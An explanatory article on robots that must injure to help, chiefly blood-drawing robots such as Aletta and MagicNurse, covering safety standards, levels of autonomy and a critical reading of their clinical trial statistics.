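# Robots that must injure to help: blood draws, injections and incisions

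## Injury, harm and the robots that must break skin

Some medical and cosmetic robots must injure a person slightly to do their job. A blood-drawing robot pushes a needle into a vein. Other robots inject drugs, harvest hair follicles for a transplant or cut tissue during an operation. Most robot safety engineering tries to prevent any injury to people near the machine, so these robots need a different definition of safety.

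That account depends on distinguishing injury from harm. An intended injury is damage to the body that a procedure requires, such as the hole a needle makes in a blood draw. Harming people means making them worse off, which an injury may or may not do. The exact definition of harm is disputed; one formal definition compares a person's outcome with what would otherwise have happened. The practical difficulty is giving a machine an objective (the goal it is built or trained to pursue) that permits the useful puncture but rules out similar-looking injuries.

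### One blood draw, four outcomes

Suppose a robot such as Aletta, a Dutch machine that works under a trained supervisor, draws blood from the inside of someone's elbow. It intentionally puts the needle through the skin and the near wall of the vein, because it can't get a sample without doing so.

Blood may leak into the tissue around the hole and cause a small bruise. The bruise is an unintended side effect, and the draw works just as well without it. But it is expected, because anyone who offers blood draws knows that some arms will bruise.

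An error is an injury that the plan excluded, such as when the needle misses the vein, comes out through its far wall or enters an artery. Designers try to prevent specific errors. *Intelligent blood collection robot*, a review of the field, describes a machine with a seven-jointed arm and a needle arrangement intended to avoid damaging the vein's lower wall.

A robot that draws blood after the patient has refused also wrongs the patient, even if it enters the vein on the first attempt and leaves no bruise. An engineer who read the robot's log would find no fault in the draw.

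The force needed to push a needle in does not reliably tell these outcomes apart. In tests on piglet cadavers, *The Effect of Needle Reuse on Piglet Skin Puncture Force* found that new 21-gauge needles, a common size for blood draws, pierced the skin at a median of 0.71 newtons (N), while deliberately blunted needles took 5.36 N. In that comparison, higher force seems to go with more damage. But *Robotic end effector for decompression of tension pneumothorax* describes a needle that saves lives by letting out air trapped under pressure in the chest. Pushing it through pig chest wall took a mean peak force of 5.2 N, nearly the same as the blunted needles in piglet skin. For people, whose chest walls are thicker, the researchers derived a requirement of 26.4 N.

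Needle depth also fails to distinguish a correct insertion from a harmful one. The pneumothorax researchers work with human chest walls up to 64.4 mm thick, so their needle may correctly travel several centimetres. That depth would be a serious error at the elbow, where even a few millimetres can be correct for one arm and too far for another.

Combining measurements helps with errors. *Towards Robot-Assisted Retinal Vein Cannulation* deals with inserting needles into the tiny veins at the back of the eye, where a fall in force may mean that the tip has entered the vein, or that the operator has slowed down or pulled back. Tracking the tip's position along with the force distinguishes a puncture from a retreat. Better sensing of this sort can detect a missed vein but not a patient's refusal, because the readings can be identical whether the patient welcomes the blood draw or refuses it.

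*Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale for robot collisions that runs from S0, no visible injury, to S4, a fatal one. S1 covers minor, reversible injuries that call for first aid, such as a skin lesion. A successful blood draw would probably be S1, as would a draw that misses the vein or one from a person who refused. A punctured artery might be S2, the class for reversible injuries that need professional treatment, but S2 also includes muscle damage, which many operations require. Telling these four outcomes apart requires knowing what was planned and whether the patient had agreed to it.

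### How ordinary robot safety works

Force and pressure limits are enough for factory robots that share a workspace with people, because the robots' work doesn't require injuring anyone. The current rules are in ISO 10218-2:2025, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) that incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots working alongside people. An annex gives contact limits for 29 places on the body. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, point out that the annex is formally guidance, although the main text refers to it and requires the firms that install robots to measure contact forces and pressures.

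DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, lists the limits used in ISO/TS 15066, and the 2025 edition of the standard kept them. If a robot clamps a person's forearm, the force must stay below 160 N and the peak pressure on the forearm muscle below 180 N per square centimetre. For hands and fingers, the force limit is 140 N. Both limits double for a brief bump to the arm or hand, since the limb can recoil.

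Pressure and force have separate limits because the first is based on pain and the second on injury. The pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed a small plunger against 100 people until pressure turned into pain. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of very slight injury. They matter most for broad or padded parts, which can overload deep tissue without putting much pressure on the skin. A robot that exceeds either limit fails the test. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* gives swelling or a minor haematoma as examples of the onset of injury. A factory robot therefore fails at roughly the force that would cause a small bruise, which a blood-drawing service accepts as routine.

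Engineers then convert the limits into speeds. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the steps. Treat the robot and the body part as two masses, with a spring between them that stands for soft tissue. On impact the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force peaks. Keeping the peak below a limit F gives a top speed of

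v = F / √(kμ), with μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂),

where k is the stiffness of the tissue and m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For a forearm, with a limit of 160 N, a stiffness of 40 N per millimetre and an effective mass of 2 kg, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may arrive at about 0.6 metres per second. At that limit the tissue stores F²/2k, or about 0.3 joules.

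A sharp needle punctures piglet skin with 0.71 N of force, less than half a percent of the limit for robot contact with a human forearm. Piglet skin is only a stand-in for human skin, but the margin is very large. Even if the skin gave way by 5 mm before breaking, the needle would do less than 0.004 J of work. A robotic blood draw is well within the rules' limits on force, speed and energy.

The needle fails the pressure limit of 180 N per square centimetre. Force equals pressure times contact area, so a smaller contact area lowers the permitted force in proportion. If the tip meets the skin over a patch a tenth of a millimetre across, the limit permits about 0.014 N, but the needle needs 0.71 N, fifty times as much. To comply, the needle would have to be blunt, spreading that force over a disc about 0.7 mm wide, nearly the full width of its shaft.

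Factory rules push designers toward blunt shapes. DGUV tells them to avoid points and sharp edges, and the 2025 standard lists rounded edges, larger surfaces and soft surfaces as ways to reduce risk. This amounts to a ban on sharp edges wherever contact is likely. When a part exceeds the pressure limit even at reduced force, DGUV recommends enlarging or padding it. That would ruin a needle, because blunting raised the force needed to pierce piglet skin more than sevenfold. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, poses much the same problem for a robot that must pierce skin.

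People who write and explain these rules have known about the problem since at least 2016. That year, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked a safety conference whether a robot too weak to hurt anyone is still acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. Kirschner and colleagues note that the standard's data come from blunt impacts and do not extend to edged or pointed ones. To fill part of the gap, they swung metal wedges, edges and thin sheets at pigs' feet, which they used as substitutes for human hands. They recorded 107 skin cuts in 1,080 trials. But they were looking for energies low enough to prevent injury, which is still the goal in factories.

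A blood-drawing robot does not violate ISO 10218-2, because the standard excludes medical uses and the "healthcare of a person" from its scope. The exclusion leaves open what should replace the standard's limits at the needle's tip. The reasoning behind those limits still makes sense for the rest of the robot, because an arm that bumps a patient's shoulder does the patient no good.

### Levels of autonomy

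If fixed limits are not enough to determine which injury is the right one, a person or a program has to decide, and surgical robots differ greatly in how they divide that work between the two. In a 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics*, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a six-level scale of autonomy, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, describes what the first five levels mean in practice.

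| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement | Da Vinci, whose instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon stays in control while the robot guides or restrains the tool | Mako, used in joint replacement |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out one specified task by itself | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
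| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot plans a task and adjusts the plan during execution | A blood-drawing robot that chooses a vein and corrects its path when the arm moves |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot plans and performs a sequence of tasks under a doctor's supervision | A robot in the position of a trainee operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs a whole operation without a human | None in use |

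The boundaries between levels are not sharp. One could put the blood-drawing robot at level 2 by treating the choice of vein as part of a single task. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Attanasio and colleagues placed most commercial machines at level 0, but a few on the US market now reach level 3.

They also distinguish automatic from autonomous behaviour. An automatic machine follows a predictable routine with small corrections and fails if conditions change too much, while an autonomous one can replan. This affects how much can be settled before an intended injury. A surgeon can inspect a fixed cutting path before the robot starts, but if the robot can replan, someone has to approve how it makes decisions as well as its initial plan.

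A remotely operated robot may make no choices itself. A surgeon using the da Vinci robot sits at a console and decides on each cut, much as they would with a scalpel in hand. Its maker, Intuitive Surgical, has argued that the surgeon is therefore fully responsible unless the equipment fails. Of the more than 3,000 lawsuits filed against the company up to 2016, two reached trial, according to Attanasio and colleagues.

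News coverage often blurs the distinction. In July 2026, ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* described two operations at the University of California San Diego to remove pigs' gallbladders. A humanoid robot led one with a surgeon assisting, and two humanoids completed the other. Surgeons operated the robots remotely, so the work belongs near the bottom of the scale despite the robots' human shape, and it offers little evidence about whether a machine can decide where to cut. The researchers favor humanoids because they fit into the space where a human assistant would stand and might one day work on a ship or in a village.

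### Three questions for every case

Any robot that breaks skin raises three questions: what determines the injury it should cause, who agreed to that injury, and who certified the robot to cause it.

Surgery with a remotely operated robot is close to ordinary surgery. The surgeon's hands specify the cut, the patient has agreed to an operation by that surgeon, and a regulator has examined a tool. As the robot makes more of the choices, it gets harder to say what specified the cut, what the patient agreed to, and what the regulator examined. The specification may be a contour that a doctor drew on a scan, a rule for ranking veins, or a control program trained on recordings of surgeons, and some of these are easier than others to check before the needle or blade moves.

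The patient has to agree to the robot's part in the procedure and be able to withdraw that agreement after the robot has started. A good specification cannot supply this agreement, because a robot can follow its specification exactly and find the right vein in someone who refused.

Certification relies mostly on rates, such as how often the robot gets blood with the first needle and how often people faint or bruise badly. No regulator can promise that a robot will never miss a vein, since people who draw blood miss veins too. Regulators can also ask whether the supervisor can stop the machine in time. Answering these questions requires trials on human arms.

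## The Aletta blood-drawing robot and its clinical trial

Vitestro, the Dutch company that makes Aletta, has been running trials of the robot on hospital outpatients since July 2023. Toon Overbeeke founded the company in 2017, after a friend told him that staff kept missing the veins of the friend's father, who had cancer. Two years later the first prototype drew blood from Luuk Giesen, now Vitestro's chief medical officer, according to both men's account in *The Robot Will Now Take Your Blood* (Bristow, 2025). Aletta received the CE mark in 2024, which allows its sale in the European Union, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it in August 2026.

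### One draw, step by step

A supervisor trained in phlebotomy (the drawing of blood) loads a cartridge of labeled tubes, arranged in the order the robot should fill them. The robot shows the patient where to put an arm, and then the patient or the supervisor presses a button to start, according to the FDA (2026). Mesko (2026) reports in *What Really Happens When a Robot Draws Your Blood* that the patient can pause or stop the procedure at any time before the needle goes in.

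The robot first shines near-infrared light on the arm. Hemoglobin in the blood absorbs the light, so veins look black in the image. The image shows roughly where a vein runs but not how deep or wide it is. The robot uses the image to model the arm and to choose where to start with an ultrasound probe. In the Clinical Chemistry Podcast episode *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026), Giesen explained that a robot that used only infrared would have to exclude people with deeper veins, including many people with obesity.

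The probe then moves over the arm while the robot sprays alcohol, which disinfects the skin and helps the ultrasound pass into it. Software works out the diameter, depth and direction of the veins from the images and rejects any that are too small or too deep. Doppler ultrasound shows the direction of blood flow, which lets the robot rule out arteries, because arteries carry blood toward the hand and veins carry it back. If no vein qualifies, the robot does not attempt the draw, and the patient goes to a phlebotomist.

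If a vein qualifies, the robot tightens a tourniquet to make the vein swell and steadies the vein so it doesn't roll away from the needle. The robot inserts the needle only when the vein's size, depth and direction all meet its criteria. It moves the needle at a set speed, aiming for the middle of the vein. When it detects blood flowing, it starts to fill the tubes. Overbeeke told Life Science Market Research that the robot releases the tourniquet once the needle is in place.

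While the needle is in the arm, the patient or the supervisor can end the draw with an emergency button. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches automatically and the draw stops, presumably so the robot can't drag the needle through tissue. Other sensors can pause the draw and alert the supervisor.

Patients told Vitestro that they dislike feeling the needle move when someone changes the tube. Aletta therefore uses a butterfly needle, which connects to the collection tubes through a flexible line, and holds it still while swapping the tubes inside the machine. It also turns each full tube over to mix the blood with the additives. After the last tube, the needle retracts and the robot applies a bandage with controlled pressure to stop the bleeding. In a small percentage of cases, staff have to press for longer. The supervisor checks that the tubes are full, and the robot fits a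 new needle for the next patient.

Bandaging is one of the robot's weaker steps. Thijs van Holten, a clinical chemist who led the research at St. Antonius Hospital, told Bristow (*Robotic Phlebotomy Trial*, 2026) that the developers are still working on how the robot applies the bandage and on the problem of blood spilling after the draw.

Vitestro's robot does most of its checking before the needle moves, which makes sense because stopping early is much better for the patient than stopping late. A stop before the puncture means only a short wait. Once the needle is in, stopping can leave a half-filled tube, and a phlebotomist may have to puncture the arm again.

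### Conditions for puncturing

Nothing in this sequence requires the robot to have a general concept of harm, or to weigh a bruise against a diagnosis. It has a list of conditions and inserts the needle only if they all hold. Suppose d is the vein's diameter, z its depth and θ the angle between the vein and the needle's path. A simplified version of the rule would be:

insert only if the vessel is a vein, d ≥ d_min, z ≤ z_max and θ ≤ θ_max.

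Aletta can puncture people without any theory of which injuries are bad because people settled that question beforehand. They decided that a blood sample is worth a small hole in a vein and that a hole in an artery is unacceptable, then described the acceptable case using features an ultrasound probe can measure. Vitestro's software uses AI algorithms to assess the ultrasound images and may use more information than this description includes.

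Engineers can check a rule like this more easily than a broad instruction to avoid harm. *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), the public registration of Vitestro's trial, includes a needle-free phase of up to 1,500 people to test the technology, including its ultrasound detection. This lets the engineers look for mistakes in vein choice without injuring anyone.

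The conditions are limited to what the designers chose to measure. A person with excellent veins can still faint. According to Mesko, people faint during robotic draws about as often as during manual ones, and Vitestro relies on the supervisor and on special chairs that make a fall less likely. People who take anticoagulants tend to bleed longer from the same puncture. ICT&health's *Blood sampling at Dutch hospital gets a helping hand from Aletta* (2026) reports that researchers at St. Antonius have since studied the robot on such patients. The conditions also don't cover whether the patient wants the draw, which is why the start button and the emergency button matter.

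The rule can also fail when the robot follows it, because the robot relies on estimates of where the vein is. Every failed needle insertion in the trial came after the robot had accepted a vein. The results don't support as much confidence as Overbeeke and Giesen have expressed. Overbeeke told Bristow that, thanks to Doppler, the system "will only ever puncture a vein", and Giesen said that the needle goes in only if the device is certain that the vein is suitable.

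### The ADOPT results

Giesen and 14 colleagues published the main results in the journal *Clinical Chemistry* in April 2026. The trial took place in outpatient departments at the Dutch hospitals Amsterdam University Medical Center, St. Antonius and OLVG. It had a single group of patients, all enrolled for a robotic blood draw. Vitestro funded the trial, Giesen designed it, and several authors are Vitestro employees with stock options or equity, according to Dark Daily (2026). Such ties are common for a new device, but they are a reason to look carefully at which figures the company emphasizes.

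The robot screened 1,743 people. It found no suitable vein in 110 of them and punctured the other 1,633. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) gives these results:

- First-stick success, meaning that the first needle insertion produced blood, was 94.5% of the people punctured, or about 1,543 people.
- Among the people punctured, the rate was 97.4% for those with obesity, 93.4% for those aged 65 and over, and 92.7% for those who described their own veins as difficult.
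- Adverse events (unwanted medical occurrences, not counting the planned puncture) followed 0.6% of draws, or about ten. All were mild.
- Hemolysis, the bursting of red cells, affected 0.3% of samples.
- A draw took about two and a half minutes.
- In a survey, 90% of patients rated the pain as less than or similar to that of a manual draw.

The most common adverse events were vasovagal reactions, in which blood pressure and heart rate drop and the person feels faint or passes out. The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026) also mentions minor hematomas, which are pools of blood under the skin.

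About 90 people had a needle put in their arm without a successful blood draw. The trial had only about ten adverse events, so the researchers can't have counted most of these failures among them. That is reasonable, because a missed vein usually heals like any other puncture. But the sample is usually what justifies the puncture, and these punctures didn't produce one. Most of these people presumably then needed a second needle. A failed first stick was about nine times as common as an adverse event (5.5% versus 0.6%), so the failure rate matters more to a person worried about being hurt for nothing.

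Under the ADOPT registration, a draw counts as successful in most phases if any blood flows into the tubes at the first attempt. The test planned for the last and largest phase was stricter, requiring all the tubes to fill sufficiently without a second puncture. A draw could pass the looser test even if the patient then needed a second puncture, so 94.5% would be a better result under the stricter one.

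Even when the robot enters the vein and fills the tube, hemolysis (the bursting of red blood cells) can spoil the sample, and someone may have to draw blood again. The registration defines a sample as hemolyzed if it contains more than 0.5 grams of free hemoglobin per liter. Hemolysis affected 0.3% of samples and was a much smaller problem than missed veins.

The adverse-event figure probably leaves out some bruises. The registration describes a passive seven-day follow-up, which usually means that patients must get in touch if something goes wrong. Many people wouldn't bother to report a small bruise that appeared the next morning. Van Holten told Bristow that bruising occasionally occurs and is comparable to that seen in routine practice.

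The trial also cannot rule out rare serious injuries. When an event does not occur among n people, a standard rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at about 3/n, which is roughly one in 540 for the trial's 1,633 people. Vitestro is aiming first at sites with at least 100 patients a day. If robots did all the draws at such a site, an injury at that rate would occur about once a week. The true rate is probably far lower. Mesko reports that the company had done nearly ten thousand draws by January 2026, and a full record of what went wrong in them would allow a tighter limit.

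### 94.5% or 88.5%

The success rate depends on whom one counts. The robot got blood on the first stick from about 1,543 people. Dividing by the 1,633 whom it punctured gives 94.5%, and dividing by all 1,743 whom it screened gives 88.5%. Equivalently, the robot accepted 93.7% of people and succeeded with 94.5% of those, and

0.937 × 0.945 ≈ 0.885.

Both figures are correct, but the 94.5% is relevant to a patient whose vein the robot has just accepted, while the 88.5% is relevant to a manager estimating how many patients will still need a phlebotomist. It implies about one in nine.

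Accounts of the trial can easily lose this difference. In its press release, Vitestro (2026) says the success rate applies when the robot had identified a suitable vein, but it reports 1,633 patients enrolled and leaves out the 110. The Pathologist left out both the 110 and the condition, and described 94.5% as the success rate in day-to-day use, in line with that of experienced staff. The FDA was more careful and compared the robot with phlebotomists only in cases where it "proceeds with a stick".

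Declining to puncture is a safety feature, and the 110 people the robot turned away left uninjured. It also raises the reported success rate, because the rate excludes these people, who are probably the ones the robot was most likely to fail with.

If the robot had tried all 110 and succeeded with half of them, it would have drawn blood from about 1,598 of 1,743 people. Its success rate would have fallen from 94.5% to 91.7%, even though it would have collected more samples. It would also have punctured 55 more people without getting a sample. To stay at or above 93%, the bottom of the published range for trained US phlebotomists, it would have needed to succeed with about 78 of the 110.

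Declining was right for these patients if the phlebotomist did better with them than the robot would have. Manual blood draws typically succeed on the first stick in 75% to 85% of people with difficult veins, according to epocrates. At those rates, a phlebotomist would miss on the first try with 17 to 28 of the 110 patients, compared with 55 for the imagined robot. On these assumptions, the patients were better off with the phlebotomist.

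The threshold can also be too strict. A robot that accepted only the easiest tenth of arms might reach a first-stick rate near 100% and be nearly useless. A company that advertises its first-stick rate has some incentive to make the threshold stricter, although one that sells relief from staff shortages also has a reason not to. Publishing the share of people punctured alongside the success rate shows the trade-off. The ADOPT registration lists that share as a separate outcome.

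### People with difficult veins

Vitestro's most attractive claim is about people whose veins are hard to find, since they suffer most from repeated attempts. The robot's 92.7% success rate excludes the 110 people it screened out, and people with difficult veins were probably overrepresented among them. The rate's advantage over the 75% to 85% typical of manual draws may therefore be overstated.

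The robot's first-stick success rate in people with difficult veins depends heavily on how many of them it turned away, as a rough calculation shows. In an earlier phase of ADOPT, 20% of participants were difficult to puncture. The same share of the 1,743 people screened here would be about 349. If the robot turned them away at the same rate as everyone else, it got blood on the first stick from about 87% of the 349, slightly better than the manual range. If all 110 people it turned away had difficult veins, the figure drops to about 63%, well below the manual range. The actual figure is presumably between the two.

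It isn't clear whether the robot collects blood from more people with difficult veins than a phlebotomist would. It seems clearer that the robot usually succeeds when it does puncture such a person. This may matter more to the patient, because being turned away without a puncture causes no pain.

The robot's success rate was higher for people with a body mass index above 30 (97.4%) than for the average patient, even though fat makes veins harder to see and feel. Ultrasound may explain this, since it shows veins that lie too deep for a phlebotomist to find. But the robot also rejects veins beyond a certain depth, so the people with obesity whom it punctured may have had better veins than people with obesity in general.

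On the Clinical Chemistry Podcast, Giesen called the study "robust evidence" that demographics don't meaningfully affect the robot's performance. The success rates alone can't establish this, because the robot could perform equally well on everyone it accepts and still accept some groups much less often. One would also need to know what share of each group it turned away.

### Earlier figures from the same trial

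Vitestro had announced results from ADOPT twice before the paper came out. In May 2024 it presented results from a pivotal phase, which it needed for the CE mark, and a follow-on phase. MLO's *Vitestro shares trial results at WorldLab 2024* (2024) carries the company's release, and Medical Device Network adds the number of participants and the adverse-event rate. The company presented newer data at a laboratory conference in 2025, as Albert (2025) reported in the magazine *CAP Today*.

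| | 2024 announcement | 2025 conference | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 609 | – | 1,743 screened, 1,633 punctured |
| First-stick success | 95% | 95% | 94.5% of those punctured |
| First-stick success, self-reported difficult veins | – | 99% | 92.7% of those punctured |
| Hemolysis | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Adverse events | 1.3%, all mild | none related to the device | 0.6%, all mild |
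| Pain less than or similar to a manual draw | 83% | 85% | 90% |
| Time for a draw | 1 min 49 s | 2 min 30 s | about 2 min 30 s |

The overall success rate hardly changes, which is reassuring, although the two earlier figures probably also cover only people the robot punctured. Sources differ on which part of the study produced the 95% from 2024. Medical Device Network presents it as the result on the study's primary endpoint. In its release, the company attributes it to the follow-on phase and reports only that the pivotal phase met its endpoints. If the pivotal phase enrolled the 374 people planned for it, the follow-on phase had about 235.

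The fall from 99% to 92.7% in difficult veins is harder to explain. Failures rose from about one in a hundred to about seven. The early sample may have been small, but it must have included at least 67 people, because a single failure in a smaller group would round to 98% or less. If the true rate were 92.7%, a group of 67 would have at most one failure only about 4% of the time. Chance may account for part of the gap. The company may also have been testing a different version of the software or a stricter threshold for accepting veins. The lower figure is the better one to use because it comes from the larger, peer-reviewed study.

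The adverse-event figures may be consistent. ADOPT records all adverse events and, separately, those the device caused. A patient who faints from fear of the needle could count toward the 0.6% without counting as device-related, so the 2025 claim of zero could be accurate and still understate what patients experienced. The apparent halving from 1.3% to 0.6% is weak evidence of improvement because it rests on about eight events in 2024 and ten in 2026.

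Vitestro also changed the robot during the trial, adding features such as the automated tourniquet. Early on, a supervisor and an operator did several steps by hand. The later figures show a longer time per draw, possibly because the robot was doing more of the work.

### No human comparison group

The published study tested only the robot, so its comparison figures for phlebotomists come from other studies. The usual benchmark is a first-stick success rate of 93% to 97% for trained US staff. Those phlebotomists worked on different patients, in different hospitals, and perhaps with a different definition of success. Human performance also varies from place to place. Gregory Retzinger, a medical director at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, told Albert that the rate there is about 92%. Aletta's rate is above that by one measure (94.5%) and below it by the other (88.5%). Which measure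 gives the fair comparison depends on how Northwestern counts a patient whom one phlebotomist looks at and passes to a colleague.

Hemolysis offers a better comparison. Giesen said on the podcast that the robot's rate was very low compared with that of manual draws at the same hospitals, which at least removes differences between laboratories. But the robot had already screened out the people with the worst veins, whom phlebotomists can't skip, and difficult draws may well damage more cells.

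The pain ratings have other problems. Patients knew that a robot was drawing their blood and were probably comparing it with earlier draws from memory. They had also agreed to try the machine, so the ratings exclude people who strongly disliked the idea. The 90% figure combines patients who felt less pain with those who noticed no real difference, and the remaining 10% rated the robot as more painful. This is good evidence that most people find the robot tolerable, but much weaker evidence that it hurts less than a skilled phlebotomist.

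A randomized trial would resolve most of these problems. Researchers would randomly assign patients to the robot or a phlebotomist and count everyone in their assigned group, including people the robot declined to puncture. This would settle the dispute over which patients to include when calculating rates. Comparing safety would require a large trial, though, with nearly 4,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between adverse-event rates of 0.6% and 1.2%.

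In one phase of ADOPT's original plan, each participant has a manual draw from one arm and a robotic draw from the other. FindATrial's *Testing a device for automated blood drawing*, a copy of a later registration, lists two phases with draws in both arms. Because each person has both kinds of draw, differences between patients affect the comparison much less. The design works well for first-stick success and hemolysis, and it lets participants compare the pain of two needles they have just felt. It is less useful for fainting, because a patient who passes out after two punctures may have been reacting to either one.

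## Blood-drawing robots in Chinese hospitals

Other robots drew blood from people before Aletta's trial began. In the first human trial, at Rutgers University in New Jersey, Leipheimer, Balter and colleagues tested a prototype on 31 healthy adults (*First-in-human evaluation of a hand-held automated venipuncture device*, 2019). Routine use on a larger scale came in China, where one robot punctured nearly 6,000 patients at a single hospital within a year and two hospitals have compared robots with nurses on the same people.

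### The Rutgers prototype

The Rutgers device automated less of the procedure than Aletta does. A doctor chose the vein, placed the device over it and marked the vein's center on an ultrasound image. The device then calculated the needle's path and drove the needle to the marked point. It got blood from 27 of the 31 people (87%). The paper reports 97% for the 25 people with easy veins, but its table of participants shows 24 successes, which is 96%. The device succeeded with three of the six people with difficult veins (a body mass index above 30 or no visible veins). The team had already excluded two recruits whose veins lay more than 8 mm deep, beyond the needle's reach.

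The 87% success rate counts every draw in which blood flowed within two insertions. People had 1.2 insertions on average. If all four people in whom the device failed had two, then between one and three of the successes also took two, which would put first-stick success at roughly 80%.

Rutgers' trial of a blood-drawing robot had no human comparison group, and Leipheimer and colleagues wrote that they had not intended a direct comparison. But the university's announcement, *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device*, described a robot that "performed as well or better than people".

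The four failures are probably the most useful result. The needle tip stopped about 0.23 mm from its target on average and was accurate even when the draw failed. But in the failures, the vein rolled sideways by about 1.3 mm as the needle pushed against it, compared with 0.3 mm in the successes. This is a reason for caution about engineering figures such as those for a new Korean robot, which marks veins with over 90% accuracy and positions itself to within 1 mm, according to IT之家's *护士扎针手抖不用愁* (2026).

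The force on the needle also differed, peaking at about 1.0 N when the needle entered the vein but rising gradually without a clear peak when the vein rolled away. A simple statistical model that combined force and sideways movement sorted all 31 draws correctly before the needle reached the vein wall. The training data included only four failures, and the team apparently tested the model on the same draws, so it may do worse on new arms. If it does work, a robot could correct its path or stop before injuring the vein, although the needle would already be through the skin.

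### MagicNurse in Shanghai

Fudan University's Zhongshan Hospital began using MagicNurse, a robot that chooses the vein and the needle's path itself using visible and near-infrared light, in September 2021. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports on its first year, in which 6,255 patients were willing to use it. Of these, 164 were excluded because they had tattoos on their arms or scars over their veins, and another 75 withdrew. The robot rejected 50 of the remaining 6,016, punctured 5,966 and succeeded with 5,628.

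| People counted | Number | Share with a successful draw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone willing to use the robot | 6,255 | 90.0% |
| Everyone who reached the robot | 6,016 | 93.6% |
| Everyone the robot punctured | 5,966 | 94.3% |

A blood draw counted as successful if every tube filled to the required volume in a single collection and the tubes containing anticoagulant (a chemical that prevents clotting) had no clots. This definition is stricter than the one in most phases of Aletta's trial.

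MagicNurse's success rate of 94.3% is almost the same as Aletta's 94.5%, but MagicNurse rejected only 0.8% of the people who reached it, compared with 6.3% for Aletta. At these rates, for every 1,000 people, MagicNurse would collect 936 samples and puncture 56 people without success. Aletta would collect 885 samples and puncture 52 people without success. Aletta's higher rejection rate would result in about 50 fewer samples and spare only about four people a useless puncture.

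The patients differed too. Staff in Shanghai had already excluded people with tattoos and scars, and patients who knew they had bad veins may not have volunteered.

 Staff in Shanghai had already excluded people with tattoos and scars, and patients who knew they had bad veins may not have volunteered.

Wang and colleagues sort the failures by cause. Their text gives a total of 388, but the causes add up to 338, which matches the patient counts. In 97 cases, the vein lay toward the side of the arm, where the robot could not angle the needle properly. In 86, a nervous patient moved after the robot had located the vein. The other 155 mostly involved thin veins, for which the robot kept searching until it ran out of time. The robot may never have inserted the needle in some of those people, although the study counts them all as punctured.

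A robot can check a vein's position and width before it inserts a needle. Stricter limits on both might have prevented many of the 252 failures in those two groups, but they would also have excluded people with whom the robot would have succeeded.

### Who is left out

Tattoos and scars can affect MagicNurse because they can change how skin absorbs and reflects the light it relies on. *Intelligent blood collection robot* adds that skin color and room lighting affect visible-light images. Leipheimer and colleagues write that near-infrared light reaches a depth of about 3 mm, so MagicNurse can miss deeper veins that Aletta would find with ultrasound. But an ultrasound probe has to stay in good contact with the skin, and movement can distort the image.

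Light also doesn't show which way blood is flowing, so MagicNurse has no equivalent of Aletta's Doppler check for arteries. The light's short range probably gives some protection, since the main artery at the elbow usually lies deeper than the veins the robot can detect. In a few people, though, an artery runs close to the surface.

Some of the 50 people MagicNurse rejected had deep or curved veins, which made a failed puncture likely. Others had long or short arms. The patient pulls a lever that moves a fixed distance to hold the upper arm in place, and if the arm doesn't fit, the robot can't find the veins. A different frame might solve the fit problem without changing the software.

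### Two draws from the same person

Wang and colleagues also recruited 154 volunteers, each of whom gave four tubes of blood to the robot and four to a nurse, ten minutes apart. This is a paired design, like the two-arm phases planned for Aletta's trial. If the two measurements have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

2σ²(1 − ρ).

When ρ is close to 1, the difference between paired samples varies very little. For example, hemoglobin had a standard deviation of about 17 grams per liter (g/L) between volunteers, but the reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of only about 3 g/L for the difference between one person's two samples. The robot's samples averaged 1.8 g/L lower. With 154 pairs, the standard error of that average is about 0.24 g/L, so the difference is clearly not due to chance. With two separate groups of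 154 people, the standard error would be about 1.9 g/L, and a difference of 1.8 g/L could not be distinguished from chance. Matching the precision of the paired design would take about 60 times as many people in each group.

Eleven of 26 laboratory measures differed significantly, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Five came from the blood count: red cell count, hemoglobin, hematocrit, variation in red cell size and average platelet size. The other six measured clotting: prothrombin time, a standardized ratio based on it (INR), thrombin time, activated partial thromboplastin time, fibrinogen and D-dimer. The differences were small, and Wang and colleagues found them all within Chinese laboratory standards. Hemoglobin, for example, differed by about 1%, which would rarely affect a diagnosis.

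The cause is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that the robot's arm restraint may have contributed, because it squeezed the upper arm for about three minutes. Long compression shortens some clotting times and raises fibrinogen, which matches the robot's samples. But it should also raise hemoglobin and the red cell count, and both were lower in those samples. The nurses also underfilled 60 of their 616 tubes, while the robot underfilled none. Too little blood in a clotting tube leaves too much anticoagulant, which can lengthen clotting times, but only 12 of the 60 tubes contained anticoagulant.

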